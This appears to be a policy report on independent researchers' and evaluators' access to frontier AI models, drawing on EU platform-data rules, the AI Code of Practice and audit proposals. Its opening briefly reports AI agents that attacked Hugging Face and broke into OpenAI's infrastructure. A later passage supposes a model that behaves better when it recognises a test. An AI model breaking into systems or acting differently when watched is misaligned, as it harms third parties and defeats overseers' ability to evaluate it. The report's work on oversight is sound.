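The investigation covered seven questions and a period OpenAI had defined, from 26 June to 13 July. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking tasks themselves had encouraged the bad behaviour. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. It also left out the agents' later break-in at OpenAI's own infrastructure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR considered the causes in training and the planned fixes essential to a full investigation, which it thought could take weeks or months.

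METR took no fee but used about $400,000 in free credits, roughly 400 times the maximum grant in OpenAI's programme for researchers. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. That model had also supplied about 5 per cent of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

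OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and cut some details of how the main model was trained. To protect METR, a statement at the top of the report disclosed whether OpenAI had removed anything else important to the conclusions, which it had not. OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the authors made changes. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that they worried a report could discourage companies from letting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

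That admission is the best evidence for a legal right of access. An investigator with such a right could still feel pressure, but would not have to worry that a harsh sentence might prevent the next investigation. A commenter on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the US, and a law to require it after serious incidents if companies don't offer it. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI eventually provided much more than the two days it had first planned, though it could have stopped at two.

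### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The Code's safety chapter turns some of this into written commitments. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the chapter covers only models with systemic risk as the AI Act defines it. Its chairs expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 companies. The chapter addresses outside testing both before and after a model's release.

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test the model before release. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for and good information security, and they must agree to protect any confidential information they need. The developer must give them adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where the test requires it, this can include access to the model's internals or to a version with minimal safeguards. Charnock and colleagues complain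 that the Code doesn't specify how much access is appropriate in practice.

The developer can go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but fails to appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Roughly, this means that it scores no higher on relevant tests than a model that has already been through the full risk assessment or was on the market before the chapter came out, and that nothing else suggests a greater risk. This exception suits minor updates and should rarely cover a model that advances the frontier. The developer decides whether its model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, but must justify the decision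 to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

After release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable released version of the model, as far as the risk in question is concerned
- that version's written reasoning, if there is any
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and its reasoning

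The developer can provide access through an API, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by letting anyone download the model. It must publish its criteria for assessing applications. It may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without their permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow conditions such as not endangering public safety. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

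Of all current AI rules, this measure is the closest to Article 40. Outsiders apply for free, and the text has no provision for the developer to set their research question, so independent researchers could qualify, not only professional evaluators. The measure also covers models that are not public, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's credit programmes, which offer only public models, could not satisfy it on their own.

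But the measure resembles the weaker of Article 40's two routes, the one for public data, because the company judges the applications. The company also writes the criteria. The measure sets no minimum number of evaluators and gives rejected applicants no way to appeal. A developer that accepted two friendly organisations might well claim to have complied, and the AI Office would have to decide whether two was adequate.

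### The proposal for auditing

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and to judge each company's systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. The attack on Hugging Face six months later supported their reasoning. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release, so audits of OpenAI's public products alone would have missed it.

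The auditors would come from private firms and non-profits. They would interview staff and see model internals, training processes, governance records and how the company allocates its computing power. For the most sensitive material, a few team members might read documents on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarise what the company could not share directly. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a shorter or redacted one. Findings would lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer held, for example after a major change to the model.

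The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor has to take on trust. AAL-1 reflects the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. For example, they might test a filter that the company says blocks questions about biological weapons, but they would have to take the company's word that the public uses the same version.

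AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, would give auditors more confidential information, let them rely less on the company's statements, and cover risks across the organisation. At AAL-4, the highest level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and trials to make them so.

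Auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient, so the proposal includes several protections. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before moving to or from industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body, like the one that supervises the auditors of listed companies in the US, would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The proposal leaves to future work the harder problem of who should pay for audits.

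Several of its authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which are obvious candidates to carry out such audits. They know current practice unusually well and also have an interest in the market growing. The proposal relies largely on insurers and government purchasing rules to create demand for audits. Auditors could choose their own methods and widen the scope when problems emerge, but they would still check a company against its claims and the applicable standards. A researcher with a question outside those standards would get a better-informed public report but no access.

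### Borrowing from platform law

Harrington and Vermeulen focused on access for researchers and borrowed openly from Article 40. They found that developers were acting as gatekeepers and wanted an independent body to decide who gets privileged access. It would vet researchers, distribute subsidised credits, and authorise access to confidential documents and unreleased models. They thought existing public bodies could do this on a voluntary basis at first. But companies had been reluctant to work even with the UK's institute, so Harrington and Vermeulen concluded that a law might be necessary.

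They took the principle that a company can object only on limited grounds from the vetted route. They also adopted the DSA's idea of an independent advisory body to help vet applications, which they thought could judge a research project's merits better than a national regulator. They suggested the National Science Foundation for the US and, if it got more staff, the AI Office for the EU.

They made one deliberate change to the Article 40 model, which requires researchers to keep reapplying for access. They wanted the option of giving particular researchers continuing access, because they had learned from experience with social media that some research, such as monitoring, has no natural end.

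The report also describes two lighter designs from other researchers. In a 2022 Stanford proposal, a review board would recommend research projects to developers, who would make the final decision. In the second design, several independent organisations would each receive an access key to share with researchers they trust, and would be responsible for any misuse. The second design looks more promising because developers would no longer choose individual researchers, and applications would not all have to go through one office.

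Harrington and Vermeulen finished their report in August 2024, more than a year before anyone could apply through the new portal, so they could judge the vetted route only by its design. The route's first year supports their doubts about leaving everything to a national regulator, though not quite for the reason they gave. The only refusal that applicants have made public was over paperwork, and a panel of scientists assessing the project's merits might still have had to return the forms.

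Some of the people who helped test the vetted route now want the law to cover more of AI. Their commentary, *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, recommends closing gaps in regulation, most urgently around large language models.

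## Application forms, refusals and waiting times

Most schemes that give outsiders free or special access to frontier models start with an application to the developer. Access to platforms' public data starts the same way, but the DSA requires the company to admit every eligible applicant. Researchers have been applying since 2023, so there is a record of how companies act when they must grant access but still decide who qualifies.

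### The forms

Each platform writes its own form. Seiling and colleagues reported in September 2025 that Snap asked applicants 8 questions and Meta asked 55. The legal conditions are the same for both companies, so Meta chose to ask the extra 47. Some questions had little to do with eligibility. Meta asked for applicants' dates of birth, and both Meta and Pinterest asked for phone numbers, which don't show whether a researcher is independent or can keep data secure.

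A long form is mostly a nuisance to someone who wants data from one platform, but a team comparing how five platforms handled the same election has to fill in five different forms and may get five different answers. The forms can also change the research. Bruns (2026), in *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*, reports that LK Seiling and Sophia Graf, two researchers who track applications, said in a talk that the forms tend to shape what applicants say they will study.

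Some platforms kept negotiating after researchers applied. Seiling and colleagues describe long exchanges in which researchers repeatedly had to narrow their purpose and the data they requested. A platform can justify each restriction because the law only covers data that a project needs, but the researchers may end up with a study they would never have designed.

AI developers seem to have asked for less. In 2024, Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes* listed seven items for researchers to email. One was a research plan of two or three sentences, and three were online profiles that applicants could leave out if they had none. Anthropic promised to get in touch within a few business days. The application was less demanding than even Snap's form, but applicants were only asking to use the company's API. Seven items would not be enough to settle the security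 questions raised by a request for an unreleased model or for model internals.

### How X handled applications

X is the best-documented platform because the European Commission investigated it and fined it €120 million, partly over researcher access. The decision, *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), became public in January 2026, when the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives posted an unevenly redacted copy. The findings below come mainly from Marsh and Seiling's *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026). The Commission had X's internal documents and heard from more than 20 researchers and experts, so the evidence is much stronger than a collection of complaints.

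For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. From August to November 2023, it had no dedicated mechanism for researchers, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. In May 2024, X's acceptance rate was 4.7 per cent. Most of the other rates are redacted, so May's may have been unusually low.

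X told the Commission about only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time, and gave no sign that they knew much about current research. It repeatedly took more than a month to reply, sometimes only after applicants followed up, but gave them two weeks to answer its questions. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based non-profit, writes in *Access Granted* that it applied to X on 17 April 2024 and by August had received neither access nor a conclusive answer.

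When X did answer applicants, it would often ask for more information on one point and then refuse the application on a completely different one. A researcher might spend two weeks documenting how they would store the data, and then be refused because X did not think their topic was a systemic risk. X gave too little detail about its refusals for applicants to contest them properly, and it did not reply to questions about them.

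X also read the law narrowly. Marsh and Seiling give the example of an American researcher who wants to study influence campaigns against elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. X would have objected that the study was about how bad actors used the service rather than how the service worked, and that the data was not "directly and exclusively" about risks in the EU. The Commission rejected both arguments. It held that research on how people use a platform counts, and that a project can look beyond the EU if this helps it understand a risk inside the EU. It also made clear that small, qualitative and exploratory studies qualify.

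Three part-time reviewers would explain the slow replies, and might explain some of the changing reasons for refusal, since overworked people who don't know the field will give inconsistent answers. They do not explain the narrow reading of the law, which someone at X had to work out and apply. X also had a commercial reason to refuse, because it sold equivalent data and steered rejected applicants towards it. The evidence doesn't show how many refusals this motive caused, but better staffing alone would probably not have fixed the process.

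In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting these failures, although the European Board for Digital Services, the group of national regulators, had called it "overall inadequate". According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, the promised changes include faster screening of applications. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes a commitment to "significantly reduced" processing times that does not specify a number of days. X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan.

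### Refusals and waits elsewhere

Comparable figures for other platforms come mainly from the DSA40 Data Access Tracker, where researchers report what happened to their own applications. *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026) gives the tracker's average waiting times and the acceptance rates that TikTok and YouTube disclosed under an EU code on disinformation.

| Platform | Average days to a decision, from the tracker | Applications behind that average | Accepted in the second half of 2024, by the platform's own count | Accepted in the first half of 2025, by the platform's own count |
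|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 69 | 17 | None given | None given |
| TikTok | 32 | 13 | 34% | 76% |
| YouTube | 13 | 3 | 33% | 61% |

The tracker's sample is tiny, and its organisers call it non-representative. It probably also over-represents bad experiences. In *DSA40 Data Access Tracker*, Klinger, Ohme and Seiling tell visitors that they set it up because more researchers were reporting rejected or delayed requests, and that explanation is most likely to attract people with complaints.

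For X, though, the acceptance rate in the tracker may be well above the company's own figure of 4.7 per cent. Seiling and Graf said in March 2026 that X had rejected about three quarters of applications. X may have become less strict after May 2024, or people who gave up early may never have reported their applications to the tracker. Either way, X seems to have refused most applicants.

According to the same talk, TikTok approved about three quarters of the applications it received. This figure may well be TikTok's own 76 per cent rather than a separate result from the tracker, which relies on volunteers reporting their own cases and so cannot show how many applications a company received in total.

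TikTok's and YouTube's acceptance rates roughly doubled from one half-year to the next, although the legal conditions had not changed. The companies may have become more willing to grant access, or applicants may have learned what to write. The published figures don't explain the rise, because neither company disclosed its common reasons for refusal. A high acceptance rate also doesn't show that researchers got what they needed. The broadcaster DW reported that the Commission had preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta failed to give researchers adequate access to public data.

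The differences in speed are more informative, even with so few cases. All three platforms applied the same conditions, so vetting alone can't explain why X took 69 days. An earlier Weizenbaum Institute study, cited by Democracy Reporting International, put the average response time at a month and a half.

Evidence can also disappear during the wait. Bekavac and Palmieri recorded what test accounts saw on TikTok during two election campaigns, then looked for the same posts through the company's research API. Between 17.7 and 23.3 per cent of the posts had become inaccessible within weeks, often because they broke TikTok's rules, and the rate was roughly double for political posts. If a researcher applies on the day a false rumour starts to spread and waits 32 days for an answer, the worst examples may be gone.

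### After approval

The tracker's published averages cover only the time until a decision, not any further wait for working credentials. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that in many cases researchers must also accept extensive contract terms before they can use an API.

OpenAI says successful applicants to its free credits programme can expect their credits around four to six weeks after the quarterly review, although its application portal says up to four weeks. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Researcher Access Program application*, an applicant who had won $5,000 in credits on 27 August was still waiting after 16 September. The programme's email address sent an automatic reply that it was closing, and the help centre sent an AI-generated answer advising patience. This is one person's account, and it probably predates the current version of the programme, because the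 award is five times today's maximum.

Researchers with working credentials can still be limited by quotas. Meta allows 1,000 queries in any seven days, and Bekavac and Palmieri calculate that collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts would use them all. The Commission found X's quotas unlawful and told the company to let researchers request more, but it did not find a breach in how long X's access lasted. A platform may therefore still be able to approve a study of how teenagers' feeds change over a school year and then end access after a few months, so a law on AI models would need to set a minimum access period.

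AI developers' programmes have similar limits. OpenAI's credits expire after 12 months, and it won't extend them. Researchers in its programme can ask for higher query limits, and those who run out of credits can apply again or pay. Researchers who need an unreleased model can't buy access to it.

### Whether AI developers would refuse and delay for the same reasons

Experience with platforms points to several causes of refusal and delay: companies that gain by refusing, too few reviewers, no fixed deadline, and no way to appeal. Most of these also apply to AI developers, though not always in the same form.

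A developer that refuses a researcher free credits saves some money but does not keep the researcher out. Anthropic tells applicants to its science programme that they can buy credits if its timetable doesn't suit them. However, it reserves unreleased models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", which are separate from the programme. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) notes that OpenAI's offer also excludes model weights and training data, which people who study AI itself have been asking for. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to weights helps to prevent misuse.

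Developers have mixed motives when they decide whom to invite. An outside tester may find something that delays a profitable release but, as Charnock and colleagues note, companies also use outside results to show governments and customers that their models are safe. They therefore have a reason to invite some evaluators, though not necessarily the most awkward ones, and they can leave out the others without having to refuse them. The Commission could investigate X's refusals, and researchers could report them to a tracker, but an evaluator who is never invited has no refusal or waiting time to report.

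The shortage of reviewers could easily be worse in AI. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* reports that the company receives thousands of applications a month for free credits for safety research, but does not say how many people read them. Deeper access needs more staff per applicant. A platform can give an approved researcher a key to an existing API, but a developer that lets an evaluator examine a model's internals has to set up secure systems and supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues warn that the few employees who know how to do this may not have time. They suggest appointing a single contact person for evaluators and using standard terms to avoid negotiating each visit from scratch.

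The developers' schemes are clearer about timing than the law on public data, which requires access "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. OpenAI reviews applications every March, June, September and December, and Anthropic does so on the first Monday of each month. Someone who just misses OpenAI's June review still waits about three months for the next one and another four to six weeks for the credits. The total is more than four months, about twice X's average in the tracker. The companies can also change these dates at any time. OpenAI had stopped taking applications for a time before it reopened the programme in February 2025.

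Both developers publish criteria, so researchers know what to address in their applications. OpenAI checks that the applicant and institution are genuine and that the proposal fits the programme's "objectives and research priorities". Anthropic judges science projects on merit, likely impact and feasibility, and screens them for biological risks. OpenAI's relevance test gives it much more freedom to refuse applications than X had, because it can decide that a study's subject is not a priority without having to stretch the meaning of a term, as X did with "systemic risk".

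Anthropic and OpenAI tell refused applicants very little. Anthropic does not reply individually to science applicants it turns down, because there are too many, and its official rules leave the choice to its sole discretion. OpenAI emails applicants after the review, but it mentions appeals only for researchers who have received a warning or lost their accounts. Neither company's descriptions of these programmes give a refusal rate or the usual reasons for refusal. Even on platforms, Marsh and Seiling found it unclear how a researcher should challenge an unfounded refusal, but TikTok and YouTube disclose how many applicants they accept.

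### Waiting for permission and waiting for a release

Platforms' waiting times are far too long for dangers that evaluators need to find before a model's release. The table compares these waiting times with the time evaluators have had for testing.

| What the clock measures | Calendar days |
|---|---|
| A vetted-researcher request, by the longest ordinary route | 233 |
| OpenAI credits, for someone who just misses a quarterly review | About 120 to 135 |
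| The regulator's first decision on a vetted request, at most, unless it extends the deadline | 112 |
| X's average decision on public data, in the tracker | 69 |
| Anthropic's next review, for someone who just misses one | 28 or 35 |
| Testing time that the EU's Code of Practice expects for most evaluations | At least 28 |
| Testing time before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 or fewer |

Charnock and colleagues take the Code's figure of 20 business days as the standard and find that outside evaluators often get much less time. Evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about as long with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models date from 2025, and developers may have allowed more time since.

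In one to three weeks, evaluators can run public benchmarks and try familiar ways of getting past a model's safeguards, but they can usually find only the obvious problems. They rarely have time to build a test for that model or to repeat one that failed for technical reasons. If a model does badly at a hacking exercise because the evaluator's software keeps cutting it off, an evaluator with a month can fix the software and rerun the exercise, while one with five days may report the low score.

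Longer windows also create problems for developers. Staff have to supervise the evaluators for longer, and the release may slip. The developer may also keep changing the model during the 20 days, so that the evaluators end up testing a version no customer will use. Giving evaluators versions from partway through training would help, because they could build and debug their tests before the final version existed, but they would need permission well before the release.

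The AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Google had released its fourth model in seven weeks. At that pace, Google would release about 19 models during a vetted request that took the full eight months allowed. Many would be minor variants that need little new testing. Even if only one in five were a real advance, an evaluator who applied when the first advance appeared would get an answer after the fourth.

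A law for AI could set shorter deadlines, but approving each project separately would still fit badly with testing before release. Article 40 applicants must describe and justify their request, and an evaluator can't do that for a model whose existence is secret. If the developer tells a regulator about the model a month before release, the application, the decision, any objection by the developer and the tests all have to fit into that month.

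Good evaluators also change direction as they learn from their tests. Someone measuring whether a model can break into a network might notice that it behaves better whenever it seems to recognise a test. Studying that behaviour would be the obvious next step, but it is a different research question and may need deeper access. METR's team at OpenAI found a gap in its data and received a fuller set for its next visit. The DSA's vetted route leaves little room for such changes, since even extending the access period requires a new application.

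### Approving evaluators in advance

Alternatively, a regulator could check evaluators once and then let them test models as they appear. This would suit much of an Article 40 application, because affiliation, independence and secure premises are facts about the applicant that change slowly. The need for particular data and its link to a systemic risk depend on the project. When the Irish regulator turned down Goanta and Iamnitchi, three of its five findings concerned affiliation, independence and security. It could have settled most of those questions before the team chose an election to study.

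Anthropic's testing partnerships already work much like advance approval, except that the company chooses the partners. A public list of approved evaluators would be about as fast and would take that choice away from the developer. The law would also have to require developers to give listed evaluators access, since being listed would otherwise be of little use.

The drawback of advance approval is that nobody examines each test before it starts. An organisation might be independent when it is approved in January, sign a large contract with one developer in June, and test a rival's model in August. A check on the August project would probably catch the conflict. Without that check, the regulator would have to rely on a duty to report such changes and on approvals that expire, perhaps every year.

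A dishonest employee with a helpful-only model is a more serious problem. A regulator reviewing each project could at least ask whether the test needed such a model. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work with several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

One compromise would be to approve organisations in advance for queries only, and to check each request for deeper access. But researchers would then wait longest to test the models that most need it. Charnock and colleagues think that the lowest level of access may be enough for a minor update, and that the deepest is most useful when a model is a big step up from earlier ones.

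It would be better to approve evaluators in advance for particular levels of access, as governments do with security clearances. Many organisations could qualify to query an unreleased model. A few, with vetted staff and secure premises, could qualify to examine its internals or use a helpful-only version. The regulator would do less checking before each test, and the developer would do more during it. Charnock and colleagues list controls that other industries already use, such as logs of everything an auditor opens, accounts that switch off automatically, and rooms on the company's premises for reading sensitive documents. These would limit leaks fairly well, but they would protect less well against someone who needs only an hour with a helpful-only model, because a log may reveal the misuse too late.

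A fixed list also favours organisations that have the resources for the paperwork, and nobody knows months ahead what expertise will be needed to study a new model. If a model were unexpectedly good at designing toxins, the right chemist might work at a university that had never applied. Approved organisations could bring in such people and take responsibility for them, much as in the shared-key design that Harrington and Vermeulen describe.

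Researchers may not need prior approval to test models already on sale. In its decision on X, the Commission took the view that eligible researchers can start collecting public data by automated means without permission, because waiting for it may be an undue delay. If the platform blocks them, they then have to show that they are eligible. A similar rule for AI would let a researcher test a released model through an ordinary account and prove their eligibility only if the developer suspended the account.

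Project-by-project approval would still suit a doctoral student who has one question about a released model and needs more access than an ordinary account provides. The student could probably wait a few months, as long as the model was still available by then. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need continued access to models that newer versions have replaced, so that others can repeat their tests. Without that access, the student could receive permission to study a model that the developer had already withdrawn.

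## Who gets access: institution, country and money

About six months before vetted-researcher access opened, Ireland's regulator asked researchers what might stop them from using it, and the most common answer was money. Researchers must also be affiliated with a research organisation to use that route. Their country should matter least, since Article 40 has no residence test. But it could matter a great deal for frontier models, because the US government has already used export controls to make a developer withdraw two of them.

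### What researchers expected

Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) drew 116 responses between March and May 2025. The regulator sent its questions to established research networks and asked people to pass them on, a method called snowball sampling that mostly reaches people who already have contacts in the field. Academic institutions employed 82 per cent of the respondents, and NGOs 12 per cent. About 27 per cent worked outside the EU, nearly half of them in the US. Ireland supplied 28 per cent, presumably because an Irish body ran the survey.

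| Barrier to applying | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Secure and stable funding | 58% |
| The application process | 47% |
| Meeting compliance requirements | 45% |
| Legal, personal or safety repercussions of studying large platforms | 43% |
| Lack of infrastructure or legal resources at their organisation | 33% |
| The same repercussions because of their particular topic | 23% |

Only 16 per cent had full funding for the work they had in mind, and another 16 per cent had partial funding. The fear of repercussions has some basis. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* reports that some platforms alluded to possible legal action against researchers and NGOs during meetings about data access.

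About 85 per cent of respondents could turn to IT specialists at work, and 74 per cent to legal services. Only 39 per cent had a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system in which researchers analyse sensitive data without taking it away. The regulator can require one for sensitive data. Researchers without their own can still get access, but they have to rely on an environment run by a platform or another provider.

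These figures probably overstate how well the field as a whole is doing, since so many of the respondents worked at universities. The Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce (2026), a group of British experts, warned in written evidence to a House of Commons committee that small universities and NGOs are less able to face a legal dispute or set up their own computer systems. Research then becomes concentrated in a few wealthy institutions.

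Of the 27 survey respondents who had used the platforms' own access programmes, 2 received all the data they asked for, 16 received part of it and 9 received nothing. This is a small group, and some of them may have asked for too much. Another 57 respondents had worked with platform data without using such a programme.

Still, 103 respondents planned to apply through the vetted route within a year. They expected to file 602 applications, 448 of them in the first six months. By 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, about a ninth of what this group alone had predicted for the first six months.

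Some of the gap arose because respondents were only reporting intentions. The regulator had warned that the numbers were only indicative, because respondents answered before the delegated act or any guidance existed. Some may have decided to wait for others to apply first. Others presumably ran into the barriers they had named, although nobody has surveyed the people who did not apply. If lawmakers create a right of access to frontier models and few researchers use it, the experience with platforms suggests that the difficulty of applying could be the reason, although developers may argue that nobody needed the access.

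### Grants that need data, and data that needs grants

According to *Research opportunities and challenges*, funders often want to know that applicants can get the data before awarding them a competitive grant, but without a grant, many researchers lack the time and legal support to get through a long application for the data.

Suppose a junior researcher wants to find out whether TikTok recommends extreme diets to teenagers. The funder asks for proof of access, which the researcher can't give. Applying for access takes months of unpaid work: writing a security plan, consulting lawyers and answering the regulator's questions. A well-funded laboratory can assign this work to existing staff. The junior researcher may have to drop the idea, and the statistics won't record that as a refusal.

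In the Irish survey, 20 per cent said their funding was in progress or depended on access to the data. That figure combines people whose funding depended on access with people waiting for an ordinary grant decision, so it gives only a rough idea of how many were in the first group.

The delegated act lets researchers apply for data access before their funding is confirmed. According to the European Commission's recitals, applicants must disclose who is funding the project, the amount and the duration, but they can report a grant application that is still under evaluation. Coordinating the access application with the grant is still awkward, because the regulator can extend its own deadline while a grant may have fixed start and end dates.

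Funders could help by making awards conditional on access or by offering small grants to cover the cost of applying. *Research opportunities and challenges* found no dedicated support for this problem and called for some.

AI researchers who only need a released model can more easily escape the circle of needing money to get access and access to get money. Someone who suspects that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Polish can buy a few hundred queries and put the results in a grant proposal. But a developer will probably want an organisation to have vetted staff and secure premises before letting it examine a model's internals, and a donor may hesitate to pay for those without a promise of access. Evaluators with such staff and premises already in place have a large advantage over newcomers.

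### Which institutions qualify

For the vetted route, the DSA borrows its definition of a research organisation from a 2019 EU copyright directive. Quintais (2025), in *What Is a ‘Research Organisation’ and Why It Matters*, sets out the definition's requirements. The organisation can be a university, an institute or any other body, but its primary goal must be scientific research, or education that includes such research. It must also be not-for-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that an EU member state recognises. No company with decisive influence over it may get preferential access to its results.

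EU legislators wrote this definition partly to decide who may copy protected works to analyse them by computer. Quintais finds it complex and warns that member states may apply it differently. An organisation could therefore count as a research organisation in one country and not in another.

Taken literally, the primary-goal test would exclude many NGOs, which do research in order to campaign. The DSA softens this with an exception for civil society groups that do scientific research. A group like AlgorithmWatch, which runs its own studies of search engines, has a good case for qualifying, while a campaign group that occasionally commissions a poll has a much weaker one.

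Coimisiún na Meán tells journalists and independent researchers that anyone can apply, but only people affiliated with a research organisation can become vetted researchers. The same applies to staff in companies' research departments. A newspaper's data reporter can't avoid this requirement by joining a university team informally, because every team member must meet the conditions and the team may not share the data with anyone else. But the delegated act accepts legal ties other than employment, so a formal university fellowship might be enough.

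People without an affiliation can still use the public-data route. X had rejected some of them, but Marsh and Seiling report that the Commission believes a platform may not refuse public data solely because a researcher has no affiliation. In a simplified guide, AlgorithmWatch (2025) explains the route to members of non-profit organisations, including journalists, and warns that many details are still unsettled. A freelance reporter could therefore count how often a false rumour appeared in public posts, but could not find out how many people TikTok had shown it to.

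Both routes also require independence from commercial interests, but there is little guidance on this. The delegated act suggests that a declaration can be enough to prove it. Coimisiún na Meán adds that disclosing a commercial interest is not enough, since the applicant must actually be independent. Its list of questions includes whether earlier funding from a platform is a problem, but the answer only restates the general rule, so a professor who took a grant from Meta three years ago can't tell from it whether to apply.

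### Researchers outside the EU

A researcher in Nairobi has the same right under Article 40 as one in Berlin, provided the research concerns a risk in the EU. X rejected applicants from outside the EU anyway, claiming data-protection grounds. The Commission replied that the law has no residency requirement. If data leaves the EU, X is responsible for making sure the transfer complies with the GDPR.

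The Nairobi researcher still has a harder time in practice, because there is no home regulator to check the application first and transferring personal data abroad may cause delays.

Researchers outside Europe and the US also had less say in how the system developed. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) found limited engagement from what it calls the Global Majority, meaning roughly Africa, Asia, Latin America and their diasporas. It warns that regulators may overlook problems such as state censorship and surveillance. CELE, an Argentine research centre, and InternetLab, a Brazilian one, did comment together on a draft of the delegated act, according to CELE's *Data Access for Researchers*.

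A Brazilian researcher has a right to data about a Brazilian election only if the project helps explain a risk in the EU, even if EU officials have listened to the researcher's views. Companies also do not reliably extend good practice to other countries. NetLab UFRJ, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, found that platforms tend to be more transparent where regulation is stronger. It sees no legitimate technical or commercial reason for the difference.

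### The United Kingdom without a right of its own

Britain has well-resourced universities and an online safety regulator, but its researchers have no domestic right to platform data. The Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce's *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (2026) gives the example of Born in Bradford, a large health study. The study's researchers can ask children how long they spend online each day, but the answers don't show what the children saw. Article 40 offers little help, because harm to children in Bradford is not a risk in the EU. The researchers could use it if they were comparing Bradford with Dublin to understand the risk in Dublin.

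Ofcom, the British regulator, can demand information from platforms for its own supervision and enforcement, but not for independent research. Ofcom's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated services* (July 2025) gave the government three options: clarify what researchers may already do, require platforms to run access schemes under a regulator's supervision, or put an independent intermediary in charge. Ofcom pointed out that clearer guidance alone would leave researchers paying to collect data, putting those with less money at a disadvantage.

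Parliament gave ministers the power to set up an access scheme in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. By June 2026, the taskforce was complaining that the government had still not published a plan for using the power.

*Final report* (Gardener, 2026) summarises the recommendations the taskforce published in September 2026. The taskforce wants clearer rules for web scraping (collecting public pages automatically), better ways for users to donate their own data, and a statutory intermediary to accredit researchers and manage secure access. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, expects these changes to arrive at different speeds. Regulators could issue guidance on scraping soon, while the intermediary still needs decisions about its funding, governance and technical design.

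The intermediary has a clear advantage over Article 40 for poorer institutions. If it ran a secure environment that every accredited researcher could use, a small university would not have to build its own. But somebody would have to pay for it, and Ofcom warned of significant costs. Ofcom also doubted whether any existing body had the necessary skills.

In its written evidence, the taskforce also asked the government to include AI systems in any access scheme. The UK's AI Security Institute can already test frontier models before release, but British university researchers have no right to do so. The institute's arrangements with developers don't help, for example, a sociologist who needs more than an ordinary account to study how a chatbot answers questions about immigration.

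### Which AI evaluators would pass

The affiliation and independence tests would select AI evaluators rather differently than developers do now. The results below are educated guesses, since no regulator has applied these tests to AI evaluators.

| Who wants to test the model | Research organisation? | Independent of commercial interests? |
|---|---|---|
| METR, a non-profit evaluator | Probably | Probably, if its free credits do not count against it |
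| The UK's AI Security Institute | Arguably, as a public body that does research | Yes |
| A university researcher with $1,000 in OpenAI credits | Yes | Probably, after disclosing the credits |
| A fellow whom Anthropic funds to study Anthropic's models | Depends on the host institution | Probably not |
| A for-profit company that a developer pays to test its model | No, unless it reinvests all its profits in research | Probably not |

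The last row matters most because Brundage and colleagues want both non-profit and for-profit auditors to examine frontier developers. One co-author works at UL Solutions, a product-testing company with shareholders. Such a company would fail the vetted route's affiliation test regardless of its contracts, although Article 40 was never meant for auditors.

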